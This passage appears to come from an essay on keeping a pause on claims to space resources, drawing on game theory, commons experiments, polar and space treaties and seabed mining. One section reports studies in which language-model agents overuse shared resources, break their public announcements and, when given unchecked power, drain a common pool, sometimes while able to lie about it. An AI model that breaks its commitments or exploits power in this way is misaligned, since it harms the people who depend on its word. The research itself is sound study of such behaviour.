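Punishment at home does little to deter claimants of this kind, though ordinary people would be far more worried about prison. Everything the crystal group owns on Earth is negligible next to the reachable galaxies, so threatening to confiscate it barely changes the group's calculation. The worst outcome for the group is getting no galaxies at all. Even with *f* at zero, deterrence in the two-claimant case requires a 47% chance of being stopped.

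Hanson's model suggests that a long race would make indifference to risk more common. A set of values with copies in many distant probes can survive the loss of any one of them, so selection favours colonists who simply maximise the average number of survivors. But he warns that this reasoning is weaker for dangers that strike many copies at once. The first claimant to break the pause would be risking everything it had on a single gamble, so his argument gives no particular reason to expect that claimant to be indifferent to risk.

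### When the game repeats

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did. They have no selfish reason to cooperate if they meet only once, but if they meet repeatedly, each can punish the other for cheating.

Suppose each side gets 0.5 in every round while both cooperate. A side that cheats gets 0.95 in that round and 0.1 in every round afterwards, because the other side never trusts it again. Let *d* be the weight it gives to the next round relative to the present one. Cooperating pays if

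0.5 ≥ (1 − d) × 0.95 + d × 0.1

This is the earlier condition with *d* in place of *q*, so *d* has to be at least 53%. A government that gave next year 95% as much weight as this year would easily meet it. Fear of losing future cooperation would keep that government from breaking the pause, even without outside enforcement.

That fear disappears if one breach decides the contest. Let *x* be the chance that a cheater gets so far ahead that it keeps its 0.95 in every later round. Even a perfectly patient claimant then cooperates only if *x* is at most 47%, so the others must have at least a 53% chance of still being able to stop a cheater, the same as without repetition. With ten equal claimants who would leave a failed cheater with nothing, *x* could be at most about 10.5%.

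MacAskill argues in the 2025 Forethought essay that countries trying to slow an explosion in AI capabilities face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because spies and hackers would make a breach very hard to hide. In his example, the United States pledges to build only a certain amount of new generating capacity each year, and China could see that it had kept the pledge and do the same. He also expects leaders to want a slowdown, since an economy that doubled every six months would threaten whoever was in power.

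The argument works well for power stations, which take years to build and are hard to hide. If one country builds too many, the other can build more of its own. But discovery helps only if it comes in time for a response. Suppose two equal claimants could each double their industry every year, and one secretly started early. If the other found out after three months and began growing at the same speed, the cheater would have a 19% lead and end up with about 54% of the total. A 10% chance of being stopped would be enough to deter it, whereas keeping the secret for five years would give it a decisive lead.

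So MacAskill's claim is plausible for industry on Earth, and perhaps around the Sun, if rivals notice a breach within a fraction of a doubling time. It is less plausible for AI software, where his essay concedes that a cheater might leapfrog its rival undetected. It mostly fails for interstellar launches, because even a rival that learns of the launch the same day may be able to threaten only a race to whatever the first probes don't reach.

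Distance further weakens later enforcement. In its essay on nightwatchmen, Forethought imagines a deal between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy, in which each spends resources on something the other values. If Andy cheats, Earl learns of it two million years later. Earl can then stop cooperating, but Andy has already had two million years of Earl's help. The news may take even longer to reach others who might trade with Andy.

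Staged release is meant to lower the stakes of each round. If two claimants were due to split each tenth evenly, one that grabbed the whole first tenth would gain an extra 5% of the total and risk the 45% it was due from later rounds. That would be a foolish trade unless holding the first tenth gave it the power to take the other nine.

### Breaking the pause out of fear

A claimant may also break a pause it would prefer to keep. Suppose two groups both want time to reflect, nobody enforces the pause, and each group thinks rushing would halve the value of whatever it took. If both wait, each gets half the resources and uses them well, for a value of 0.5. A group that breaks the pause alone gets 95% of the resources, but rushing reduces their value to 0.475, so neither group gains by breaking the pause if the other waits.

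However, if one group waits while the other breaks the pause, the group that waited gets 5%. If both break it, each gets a value of 0.25. Waiting is then better only if the chance of the other group breaking the pause is below one in nine. A group that put the chance at 15% would break the pause, and a rival that guessed this would have reason to break it even sooner. Experiments on shared resources can measure how often real groups act on such fears.

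The fear grows with the number of claimants. If each of nine rivals independently has a 2% chance of breaking the pause, the chance that at least one will is about 17%.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes this problem. It says that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The employees asked the US government, rather than asking their employers to stop, to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown, so that each company could hold back without having to trust the others.

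### Paying claimants to wait

Another way to keep a claimant in the agreement is to raise *s*, the share it gets by waiting. MacAskill suggests that the United States could promise to share the power and benefits of superintelligence and to respect Chinese sovereignty. In return, China might let the Americans proceed alone. He thinks the promise would be in America's interest too, because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing.

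For most governments that is probably true. Under the square-root rule, the certain 80% is worth 0.89 and the gamble only 0.8. But a claimant whose value is proportional to its share values them equally, so MacAskill's argument gives the crystal group no reason to settle.

Such payments help most when the claimants are unequal. Suppose a strong claimant could win 95% by a breach and a weak one 30%, and either would keep 10% if stopped. Under an even split, the strong claimant would hold back only if *q* was at least 53%. If the strong claimant got 74% and the weak one 26%, both would hold back at a *q* of about 25%. If both could win 95%, such payments wouldn't help, because paying one to hold back would make the other more tempted to breach.

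The unequal deal gives each claimant a share based on the damage it could do. A country that expected such negotiations would therefore have a reason to build launchers beforehand so it could ask for more. The weaker party also has to believe it will receive its 26% at the end, when the stronger party may no longer need its consent. Weeds mentions that side payments are difficult to arrange even between two firms, which can at least sign a contract and go to court.

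### A company that held back

The AI company Anthropic has slowed down without an agreement. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Amodei was willing to extend it.

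Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The project thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic stopped one training run, while its other research continued.

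Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more. If Anthropic kept doing this throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These results come from one model of a process nobody has yet observed, but they suggest that a pause may achieve little if it leaves the main alternative open.

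Some people doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. Under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on LessWrong, one commenter wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake pause after such a public statement. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers to safety work, and defended its refusal to stop completely. This commenter argued that stopping alone is a bad bet if a fast race has an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead and a 60% chance with someone else in the lead. The percentages are invented, and the argument rests on the fear that a rival will take the lead.

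In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He expects one company's careful behaviour to spread to others through milder means. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies that lost out, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. On this account, restraint brings a company an immediate benefit, which offsets some of what it gives up by holding back.

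Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so it would require an international agreement. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible to show China that the offer is serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing. That plan depends on being able to resume. Anthropic can start its training run in January and still compete, but a claimant who waited while a rival's probes left for every reachable galaxy would not get a second chance.

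## Experiments on groups that share a resource

Laboratory games let researchers change who has to obey a rule while keeping everything else the same, so the games give a rough measure of how often people break a limit because they fear others will.

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes the game most like a pause on claims. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills and goes to five new people. If they take more, it does not refill, and everyone who would have come later gets nothing. After each group there is an 80% chance of another. The players earn nothing by leaving units behind, much as people alive today would earn nothing from a distant galaxy they left for their descendants.

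When everyone chose alone, 68% of players took no more than a fair share of ten units, but few pools stayed full. The second group received a full pool in only four of the 18 games that reached that stage. The third group received one in two games, and the fourth in none. In most groups, a minority of the players caused the depletion. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If each of five players has a 68% chance of taking a fair share or less, all five do so only about 15% of the time.

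In another version, the five players voted on how much to take, and each had to take the median of their votes. All 20 pools survived until their games ended. Purely selfish players would have voted to empty the pool, so the result depended on most people caring about strangers who came later.

Most of the effect probably came from counting votes. If 68% of people favour restraint, a group of five will include at least three of them about 81% of the time. But the share who favoured restraint also rose to 88%, which raises that figure to nearly 99%. Hauser and colleagues attribute the rise to people who care about later groups but don't want to hold back while others take more. If they are right, about one player in five broke the limit out of fear or resentment. The true share may be lower, because one vote often changes nothing, so voting generously takes less sacrifice than acting generously.

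The vote still worked fairly well when people had to give up more. Each time the researchers lowered the limit by ten units, from 50 to 40 and then to 30, the chance that a pool survived fell by about 15 percentage points.

### Leaving two people out

Some parties would probably not join a moratorium on space claims. Hauser and colleagues tested a similar case by having three of the five players vote among themselves on how much to take, then each take the median amount. The other two took as much as they liked, without learning the result of the vote.

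To compare the rules over a longer period, the researchers simulated 10,000 pools by drawing at random from the players' real decisions. After 15 groups, 84% of the pools survived when the vote bound everyone, and 1.5% when it bound three players out of five. That works out to a survival rate of about 99% per group under the full vote and 76% under the partial vote. The partial vote usually saved the pool for a single group, but few pools lasted because each had to survive every group in turn. At the same rate, fewer than a third of the pools would survive 100 groups even under the full vote.

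Members of the partial vote could in principle make up for the outsiders. If both outsiders took 20 units, the three members could still save the pool by taking about three each. Members of a space moratorium could not compensate in this way, because non-members could take any galaxy the members left alone. The laboratory result may therefore overstate how well partial agreements work. The experiment also favored full agreements, because the experimenters' software enforced the vote and nobody could cheat.

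Players might instead restrain one another. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020), people in a similar game could punish members of their own group, but not of earlier or later ones. Punishment only partly sustained cooperation. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), players had a 50% chance of passing the pool on to themselves. They took less from it, except when they heard a recording of people chatting. The researchers suspect that the noise made the group seem larger and the players' own chance of benefiting smaller. People who expected to live for 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's example, would have a similar stake in the future, but the effect may not be very robust, since background chatter could cancel it.

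### A danger line that nobody can locate

Restraint also depends on whether people know how much is too much. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes an experiment with 400 students at a German university, divided into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at 10 cents each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip paid each of the ten players five cents. In the basic version, every player lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. Before buying, the students announced how many chips they intended to buy, but the announcements weren't binding.

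When the students knew that the threshold was 150, their groups avoided the loss 18 times out of 20. Whether they also knew the size of the loss made no significant difference. When they knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200, all 20 groups suffered the loss. These groups bought fewer than 80 chips on average.

The difference comes from the players' incentives. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips. The last player can spend €6 on 15 chips and avoid losing €15, so it is in that player's own interest to buy them. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the group has already bought more than 100. An expensive chip costs €1 and cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. It also pays each player five cents. The ten players together gain €2, but the buyer gets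 only 20 cents of that.

Uncertainty about the threshold also made students less likely to keep their pledges. When they knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When they didn't, they pledged slightly more on average, but roughly four in five bought fewer chips than they had pledged. Two groups missed the known threshold, each because a single member bought far fewer chips than promised.

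In space, the dangerous amount might be the share of the Sun's energy at which one claimant can ignore everyone else. Nobody knows what that share is, so each claimant can tell itself that taking a little more will do no harm. Negotiators can write a number into a treaty, such as MacAskill's trigger at 1% of Earth's economy, which would make breaches easier to recognise. But that number would not be a known threshold for harm like the one in the experiment, where the loss began below 150 chips. A ban on leaving the solar system has less of this problem, because a single self-copying probe could do the harm.

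In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg point out that theory predicts a sharp divide, with cooperation succeeding when uncertainty about the tipping point is small and failing when it is large. More research on where the danger starts would therefore do little to help if it reduced the uncertainty but still left it large enough for cooperation to fail.

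### Moving before a rival does

*Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008) tested what 72 American students did when a player could gain by acting first, which neither experiment described above allowed. Each student watched the value of an investment on a screen. The value moved at random but tended to rise, and the investment could disappear at any moment. Investing cost each student a different amount between 50 and 80 points, and only that student knew the amount. Students first played alone, then in groups of three in which the first to invest took everything.

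For a student with *n* rivals and a cost of *C*, a good approximation to the best value at which to invest is

V = (nC + 80) / (n + 1)

as long as this is below the value at which the student would invest alone. A student with a cost of 50 and no rivals should wait until the investment is worth 75 or 90, depending on the version of the game. With two rivals the formula gives 60. With nine it would give 53, so a profit of at least 25 points shrinks to three.

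The students behaved much as the theory predicts. Playing alone, they typically invested at about 80 in one version and 87 in the other, where waiting was worth more. With two rivals, they invested at 66 or 67 in both versions, so the greater value of waiting no longer delayed them. The student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time, and the one with the highest cost less than 5%. Over 25 rounds, the students also came to accept smaller profits, which suggests that practice made them hastier.

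These students had made no promises to each other or anyone else, so the experiment measures the temptation to move early, not how well an agreement would restrain it. They earned about $20 each. A claimant deciding whether to launch would have far more to gain, but also far more time to think and perhaps more to fear from its rivals. The finding most likely to apply to claimants is which participant moves first. The crystal group resembles the student with the lowest cost because it needs no ethical debate before it launches.

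### AI agents that share a lake

AI delegates like those Christiano imagines for Alice and Bob could decide for the claimants whether to keep or break a pause. Researchers have begun to test AI agents in similar games.

Much of this work builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double every month up to the limit, so each agent can safely take ten tons a month. Two other scenarios apply the same mathematics to sheep and river pollution.

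GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, keeping the resource going for the full 12 months in 53% of its runs. Smaller models such as Llama-3-8B used it up in the first month. Many agents seem not to have foreseen what their own catches would do. When the researchers added a sentence about what would happen if everyone took more than a stated limit, the resource lasted four months longer on average. Agents that couldn't talk to each other overused it by 22% more. Adding one newcomer told to maximise its own profit cut GPT-4o's survival rate to 33%.

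Newer models can sustain a shared resource without talking to each other, at least when it is plentiful. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Four copies of a model shared an energy reserve, with instructions to keep their own electricity running. All three models preserved the reserve as long as it could refill fast enough to meet their needs. When their needs exceeded the maximum refill rate by 10% or 20%, all three overdrew the reserve and later ran short.

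Selfishness alone does not explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that perfectly selfish users would keep the reserve going if they gave each round 95% as much weight as the one before. The agents behaved like users who cared much less about later rounds. An owner who wants a delegate to wait for centuries would have to worry about such impatience even if the delegate faithfully served the owner's interests.

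*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in 3,950 games. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and can pay some into a pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a disaster may destroy whatever they have kept. Four of the models paid about a fair share whenever there was any risk of disaster, and four paid even when there was no risk and paying could only lose them money. Several could say which choice would earn them more but still didn't change what they did.

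That looks more like a habit than a judgement about the stakes, and an owner can weaken it. When the researchers told agents that only their own cash mattered, most paid less in the games without risk. The crystal group would presumably write instructions like this. Experiments with copies of one model also make cooperation look easier than it is. When Huynh and colleagues mixed two models, one agent that stopped paying in the last round often caused a group to fail when the other members had paid exactly their share.

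### Promises, sanctions and laws

A pause depends on agents keeping their word even when they would gain by breaking it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned each of nine models a public announcement of what it would do, then let it choose its action in private. Across six games, one of them about a shared fishery, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases. Some departures helped the whole group, and most of the models' written reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise. The models may have ignored the announcements because they had not chosen them, and there was no penalty for doing so.

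Penalties help only if someone is willing to impose them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round to keep or contribute to a common project. The agents could join a group that let members spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in an earlier experiment. Several models trained to reason at length before answering contributed much less, including o1-mini, which contributed 5.4 and usually avoided the group with sanctions. The most cooperative models gave many rewards and almost no punishments, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether these models would punish a defector.

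*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to make cooperation worthwhile for each player. In single games without any of these arrangements, all six models tested defected throughout. Playing repeatedly with the same partner helped, but much less when partners changed, as they surely would over a pause of several centuries. The two arrangements that worked best were a contract under which players paid each other depending on what they did, and a mediator with a published plan, to which each player could hand over its decision. A mediator can hold back on behalf of those who join and still protect them if others stay out, rather like a pause that begins only when every major claimant has signed. Software carried out the contracts and the mediator's plan in the experiment, but rivals in space would have to build a way to carry out agreements that they trusted as much.

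Agents can also write the rules themselves. In Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents in a version of GovSim proposed laws as short computer programs, voted on them and were bound by the results. When fish were plentiful, the share of communities that lasted the full game without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%.

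The agents often drafted laws that would have saved the others by removing someone, then voted them down. Rehm had the models vote on versions of one such law that differed in when the removal took effect. The law passed 8% of the time when the removal was immediate, which meant the ballot named the agent to be removed, and 55% of the time when the removal came later and the ballot named nobody. This fits MacAskill's idea that countries should agree on conditional rules before they know who will be ahead. But in Rehm's game laws ran automatically once passed, so the agent who turned out to lose could not withdraw.

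### One player without a limit

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tests the nearest AI counterpart to a powerful non-member. Four copies of a model draw on a pool that doubles after each round, up to a limit. Borah then gives one copy an advantage. A "boss" moves last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same cap on withdrawals as they do. A "king" also moves last and can take everything left. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

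| Model | Equal players | With a boss | With a king | With a king who can lie about the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equal players succeeded partly because the rules give everyone a share of whatever stays in the pool. Even so, GPT-5 went from a perfect record to complete failure when one of its copies lost its cap. Good behaviour among equals did not reliably predict how a model would behave with more power. This matters because a claimant could become much stronger than its rivals during a pause.

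A pool that survives under a king may not be safe either. In the longest-lasting runs with GPT-4o and o3, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one. Borah's kings had their power from the start, and none of these games, with people or with AI agents, let a player become king by breaking an agreement. The first successful launch might make someone king in that way. In the game run by Hauser and colleagues, exceeding the limit emptied the pool for good, but whoever broke the limit got at most ten units more than a fair share and had no power over anyone who came later.

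## What happened to treaties and funds that held resources open

Governments have used treaties to keep Antarctica, the Moon and planets, and the deep seabed free of new claims for decades, without software to enforce the rules. A country that breaks one of these treaties still has to trade and negotiate with other countries, whereas the owner of a distant star system would not. Even so, the record shows which countries wanted to make claims, what held them back and what changed their minds. Alaska's oil fund and Russia's privatisation vouchers provide evidence of what people do with wealth they hold in common or receive in equal shares.

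### Antarctica

By the 1950s, seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped, and in 1952 Argentine forces fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and reserved the right to make their own.

Twelve countries, including all seven that claimed territory in Antarctica, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Article IV left the dispute over those claims unresolved. A country that joins does not give up any claim it already has, but while the treaty is in force, no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a country does can strengthen or weaken any claim. A base built in 1970, for example, does not improve its owner's title to the land. This removed much of the reward for getting there first, and every government could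 tell its voters that it had conceded nothing.

The same article would do less to discourage settlement around another star. A country wants legal title in Antarctica because rivals can sail there and contest its possession. If the crystal group held a well-defended star system, it would hardly care that its settlement had no legal weight.

The Antarctic Treaty bans military bases and lets voting members inspect any station at any time. It survived a war between two of its members. In June 1982, as the Falklands War ended, Britain and Argentina both sent delegates to Wellington to discuss Antarctic minerals.

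The 1959 Antarctic Treaty contained no rules on mining, and the oil shocks of the 1970s made that gap look important. In 1977 the members agreed to hold off on mining while they negotiated, and in 1988 they adopted a convention that would have allowed it under strict supervision. The convention could not take effect unless the countries that claimed territory ratified it, and in 1989 two of them, Australia and France, refused. Earlier that year the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had spilled oil in Alaska and an Argentine supply ship had run aground near an American station in Antarctica, which made the risks easy to picture. In 1991 the members signed the Madrid Protocol, which took effect in 1998 and bans all mineral activity except scientific research.

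The ban on mining in Antarctica has no end date, though people often describe it as expiring in 2048. Until then, only a unanimous vote of the protocol's voting members can change it. After that, any voting member can call a review conference. A majority of all the protocol's members would then have to adopt the change, including at least 20 of the 26 countries that had a vote in 1991. Three-quarters of the current voting members would also have to ratify it, including all 26 of those countries. Even then, the ban would stay until a binding set of rules for mining was in force.

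The United States insisted on a withdrawal clause. If a conference adopts a change to the mining ban and the change has not taken effect three years later, any member may withdraw on two years' notice. The earliest a country could lawfully leave this way is therefore about 2053, and only if 20 of the original countries had already voted to loosen the ban.

The ban has faced little pressure so far, because oil companies can find cheaper oil almost anywhere else. Russia's intentions worry the other members most. In 2020 Rosgeo, a state-owned survey company, estimated that the seabed around Antarctica might hold about 70 billion tonnes of oil and gas. Russia calls its surveys scientific, which would make them legal, but a seismic survey for science looks much like one for oil.

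Restraint has been harder to maintain in Antarctic fishing, because the krill there are worth catching now. The countries that manage the fishery had a rule that spread the catch over four areas to protect the places where penguins and whales feed. The rule lapsed in 2024 because they could not agree to renew it. In 2025 the boats concentrated on the best grounds and reached the overall limit of 620,000 tonnes for the first time, so the season closed about four months early. The overall limit was still in force because it didn't need renewing. This supports the earlier suspicion that expiry dates suit permissions better than prohibitions.

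### The Moon and planets

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans "national appropriation" of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, whether by claim of sovereignty, by use or by occupation. Neither superpower knew then which would reach the Moon first, so the ban protected each of them in case the other did. That fits MacAskill's advice to agree on rules before anyone knows who will be ahead. When American astronauts planted a flag in 1969, Congress declared by law that it was a symbol of national pride and not a claim.

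More than 110 countries belong to the Outer Space Treaty, and none has claimed territory on the Moon or any other celestial body. But a country can leave on one year's notice, and owning part of the Moon would have brought little benefit so far.

Lawyers have argued for decades about whether Article II also covers material extracted from the ground. Some compare lunar ore to fish from the high seas, which belong to whoever catches them although nobody owns the sea. Others argue that mining is a form of use, and the article forbids appropriation by use. Practice has favoured the first reading. Sotheby's sold a few specks of Soviet moon rock in 1993 for $442,500, and in 2020 NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies for a total of $25,001, largely to set a precedent.

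The Moon Agreement of 1979 makes the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind and commits members to set up an international regime to govern mining once mining is about to become feasible. Only 17 countries remained in the agreement after Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, and none of them has launched its own astronauts. France and India signed but never ratified it.

One defect was that members would have had to negotiate the terms just as mining became practical, when the leading countries would know they were ahead and have the least reason to share. MacAskill's conditional rules avoid this problem only if countries agree on the content of the rules in advance, rather than agreeing to negotiate once a trigger is met.

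The American property law of 2015 took the opposite approach to the Moon Agreement. It lets an American company own the ore it extracts from an asteroid but not the asteroid itself, because the law disclaims sovereignty over any celestial body. Japan later adopted a similar law.

The distinction between claiming a resource and extracting it makes sense for small-scale mining but disappears for a self-copying probe. A company that processes an entire asteroid has used it up without claiming it. Similarly, the crystal group could convert a whole star system into crystals and call it extraction. A ban on claims that permits unlimited extraction would therefore not hold open any of the resources that matter to the undecided group.

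The American reading has spread through the Artemis Accords, which eight countries signed in October 2020. *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Vietnam became the 78th signatory on 28 October 2026. Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. They also accept temporary "safety zones" around one another's operations, which critics regard as territorial claims in practice. China and Russia have not signed. The accords are not binding, but 78 governments have now endorsed one answer to a question that the drafters of Article II left open. The United States gained this support without amending the treaty.

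Orbital positions about 36,000 kilometres above the equator have been very valuable for decades, because a satellite there stays over the same spot on the ground, which is ideal for broadcasting. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries, including Colombia, Kenya and Indonesia, claimed the stretches of this orbit above them, and the countries with satellites ignored the claims. Operators get positions through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, mostly in order of application. In 1988 its members also set aside at least one position in certain frequency bands for every country, including those without satellites.

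Governments have held part of a valuable resource open for latecomers. But they had a strong reason to cooperate, because satellites that use the same frequency too close together interfere with each other. Even the most powerful operator needs the others to follow the rules, as with Intelsat.

### The deep seabed

The deep seabed is now the closest example of a current test of a pause on claims. Parts of the Pacific floor are covered with potato-sized nodules that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, warned that the countries with the best technology would divide the seabed among themselves. In December 1969 the General Assembly voted by 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, that nobody should exploit the seabed beyond national waters until an international regime existed. The countries best placed to mine, including the United States,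 voted against the resolution, which didn't bind them.

In 1974 an American company, Deepsea Ventures, tested the ban by claiming exclusive rights to about 60,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor. The US State Department declined to recognise the claim. But in 1980 Congress passed a law that let the government license American companies to mine in international waters, though commercial mining could not begin before 1988. Congress described the law as temporary, pending a treaty.

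Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national waters is the common heritage of humankind. No country can claim it, and members must share the profits from mining it. The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, controls all mining of this seabed. To protect latecomers, a company from a rich country that applies for an area must offer one large enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The company has a reason to divide the area fairly because the Authority chooses which half to keep. The Authority reserves that half for developing countries or for its own mining arm, the Enterprise.

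President Reagan refused to sign the convention. The United States objected to compulsory transfers of technology, limits on production and its lack of influence over decisions. In 1994 the members gave way on most of these points to bring in the industrial countries. Most of those countries joined, but the US Senate never approved the convention. The members still keep a place for the United States. When they elected a new Council in July 2026, Italy took a seat on the understanding that it would hand it to the United States if the US ever joined, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

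This counts against offering a strong claimant concessions to wait. The members made most of their concessions in advance, and the country they most wanted to attract accepted no obligation in return.

For three decades the arrangement held mainly because nobody was ready to mine. The Authority has issued no contracts for commercial mining and 31 for exploration, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Authority has been working on a mining code since 2014 and has often missed its deadlines. The delay has acted as an unofficial moratorium. Forty-six countries now want an official one, or a precautionary pause, until scientists know more about the damage mining would do.

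But the delay also weakened support for the system. Many contractors spent much less on exploration than they had planned, and told the Authority this was because the rules were missing. A company that had already invested heavily had reason to look for another regulator.

### The American route around the Authority

On 24 April 2025, President Trump signed an order to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters under the 1980 law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within days. The company's subsidiaries already held exploration contracts from the Authority for many of the same areas, and the Pacific states of Nauru and Tonga sponsored them.

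The application has since grown from about 25,000 square kilometres to about 65,000 in the version filed in early 2026, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA EIS Process Begins for TMC USA's USA-B Nodule Exploration License* reports that the company has also applied to explore a second area of roughly 122,000 square kilometres, where it estimates there are 1.02 billion tonnes of nodules.

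By December 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the American agency in charge, had certified the first application's request for an exploration licence. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that the agency had kept the relevant documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The Metals Company expects a decision on both the licence and a permit for commercial mining by mid-December. Its shares rose 13% on the morning it announced this, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

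In a separate sale on 19 November, the US government auctioned two leases off American Samoa that cover about 127,500 square kilometres. Seas At Risk's *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases* (2026) notes that this seabed is under US jurisdiction, so the sale did not break the international regime. The leases don't yet allow mining, and Seas At Risk adds that no company has begun to mine the deep sea commercially. Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026) reports that the winning bid was $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. At that price, a small chance of future profit is enough to make a claim worthwhile.

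### How the other countries responded

The Authority's head, Leticia Carvalho, warned in March 2025 that mining without its approval would violate international law. The members agree, and in July 2026 they reaffirmed that only the Authority may regulate mining in international waters, but they found it harder to agree on what to do.

In January 2026 the Authority asked all 21 of its contractors whether anything might put them in breach of their obligations, and all answered no. Two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, then took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop the inquiry. On 18 July the tribunal let the inquiry continue but ordered the Authority to respect the companies' right to a fair process.

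A few days later, the Authority's Council extended Nauru Ocean Resources' exploration contract by five years, even though its parent company was seeking American permission to mine the same region. Many delegations wanted to keep the renewal separate from the inquiry, and several insisted that the renewal was not a judgment on the company's conduct, which is a reasonable legal position. Greenpeace thought the extension set a dangerous precedent.

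The earlier condition for holding back supports Greenpeace's argument. If a company can apply elsewhere and still keep its contract, a failed breach leaves it about as well off as waiting would have. The chance of being stopped would then have to be 100% to deter it. The Authority could make failure worse than waiting by cancelling the contract when the inquiry ends, but until then the company has both options.

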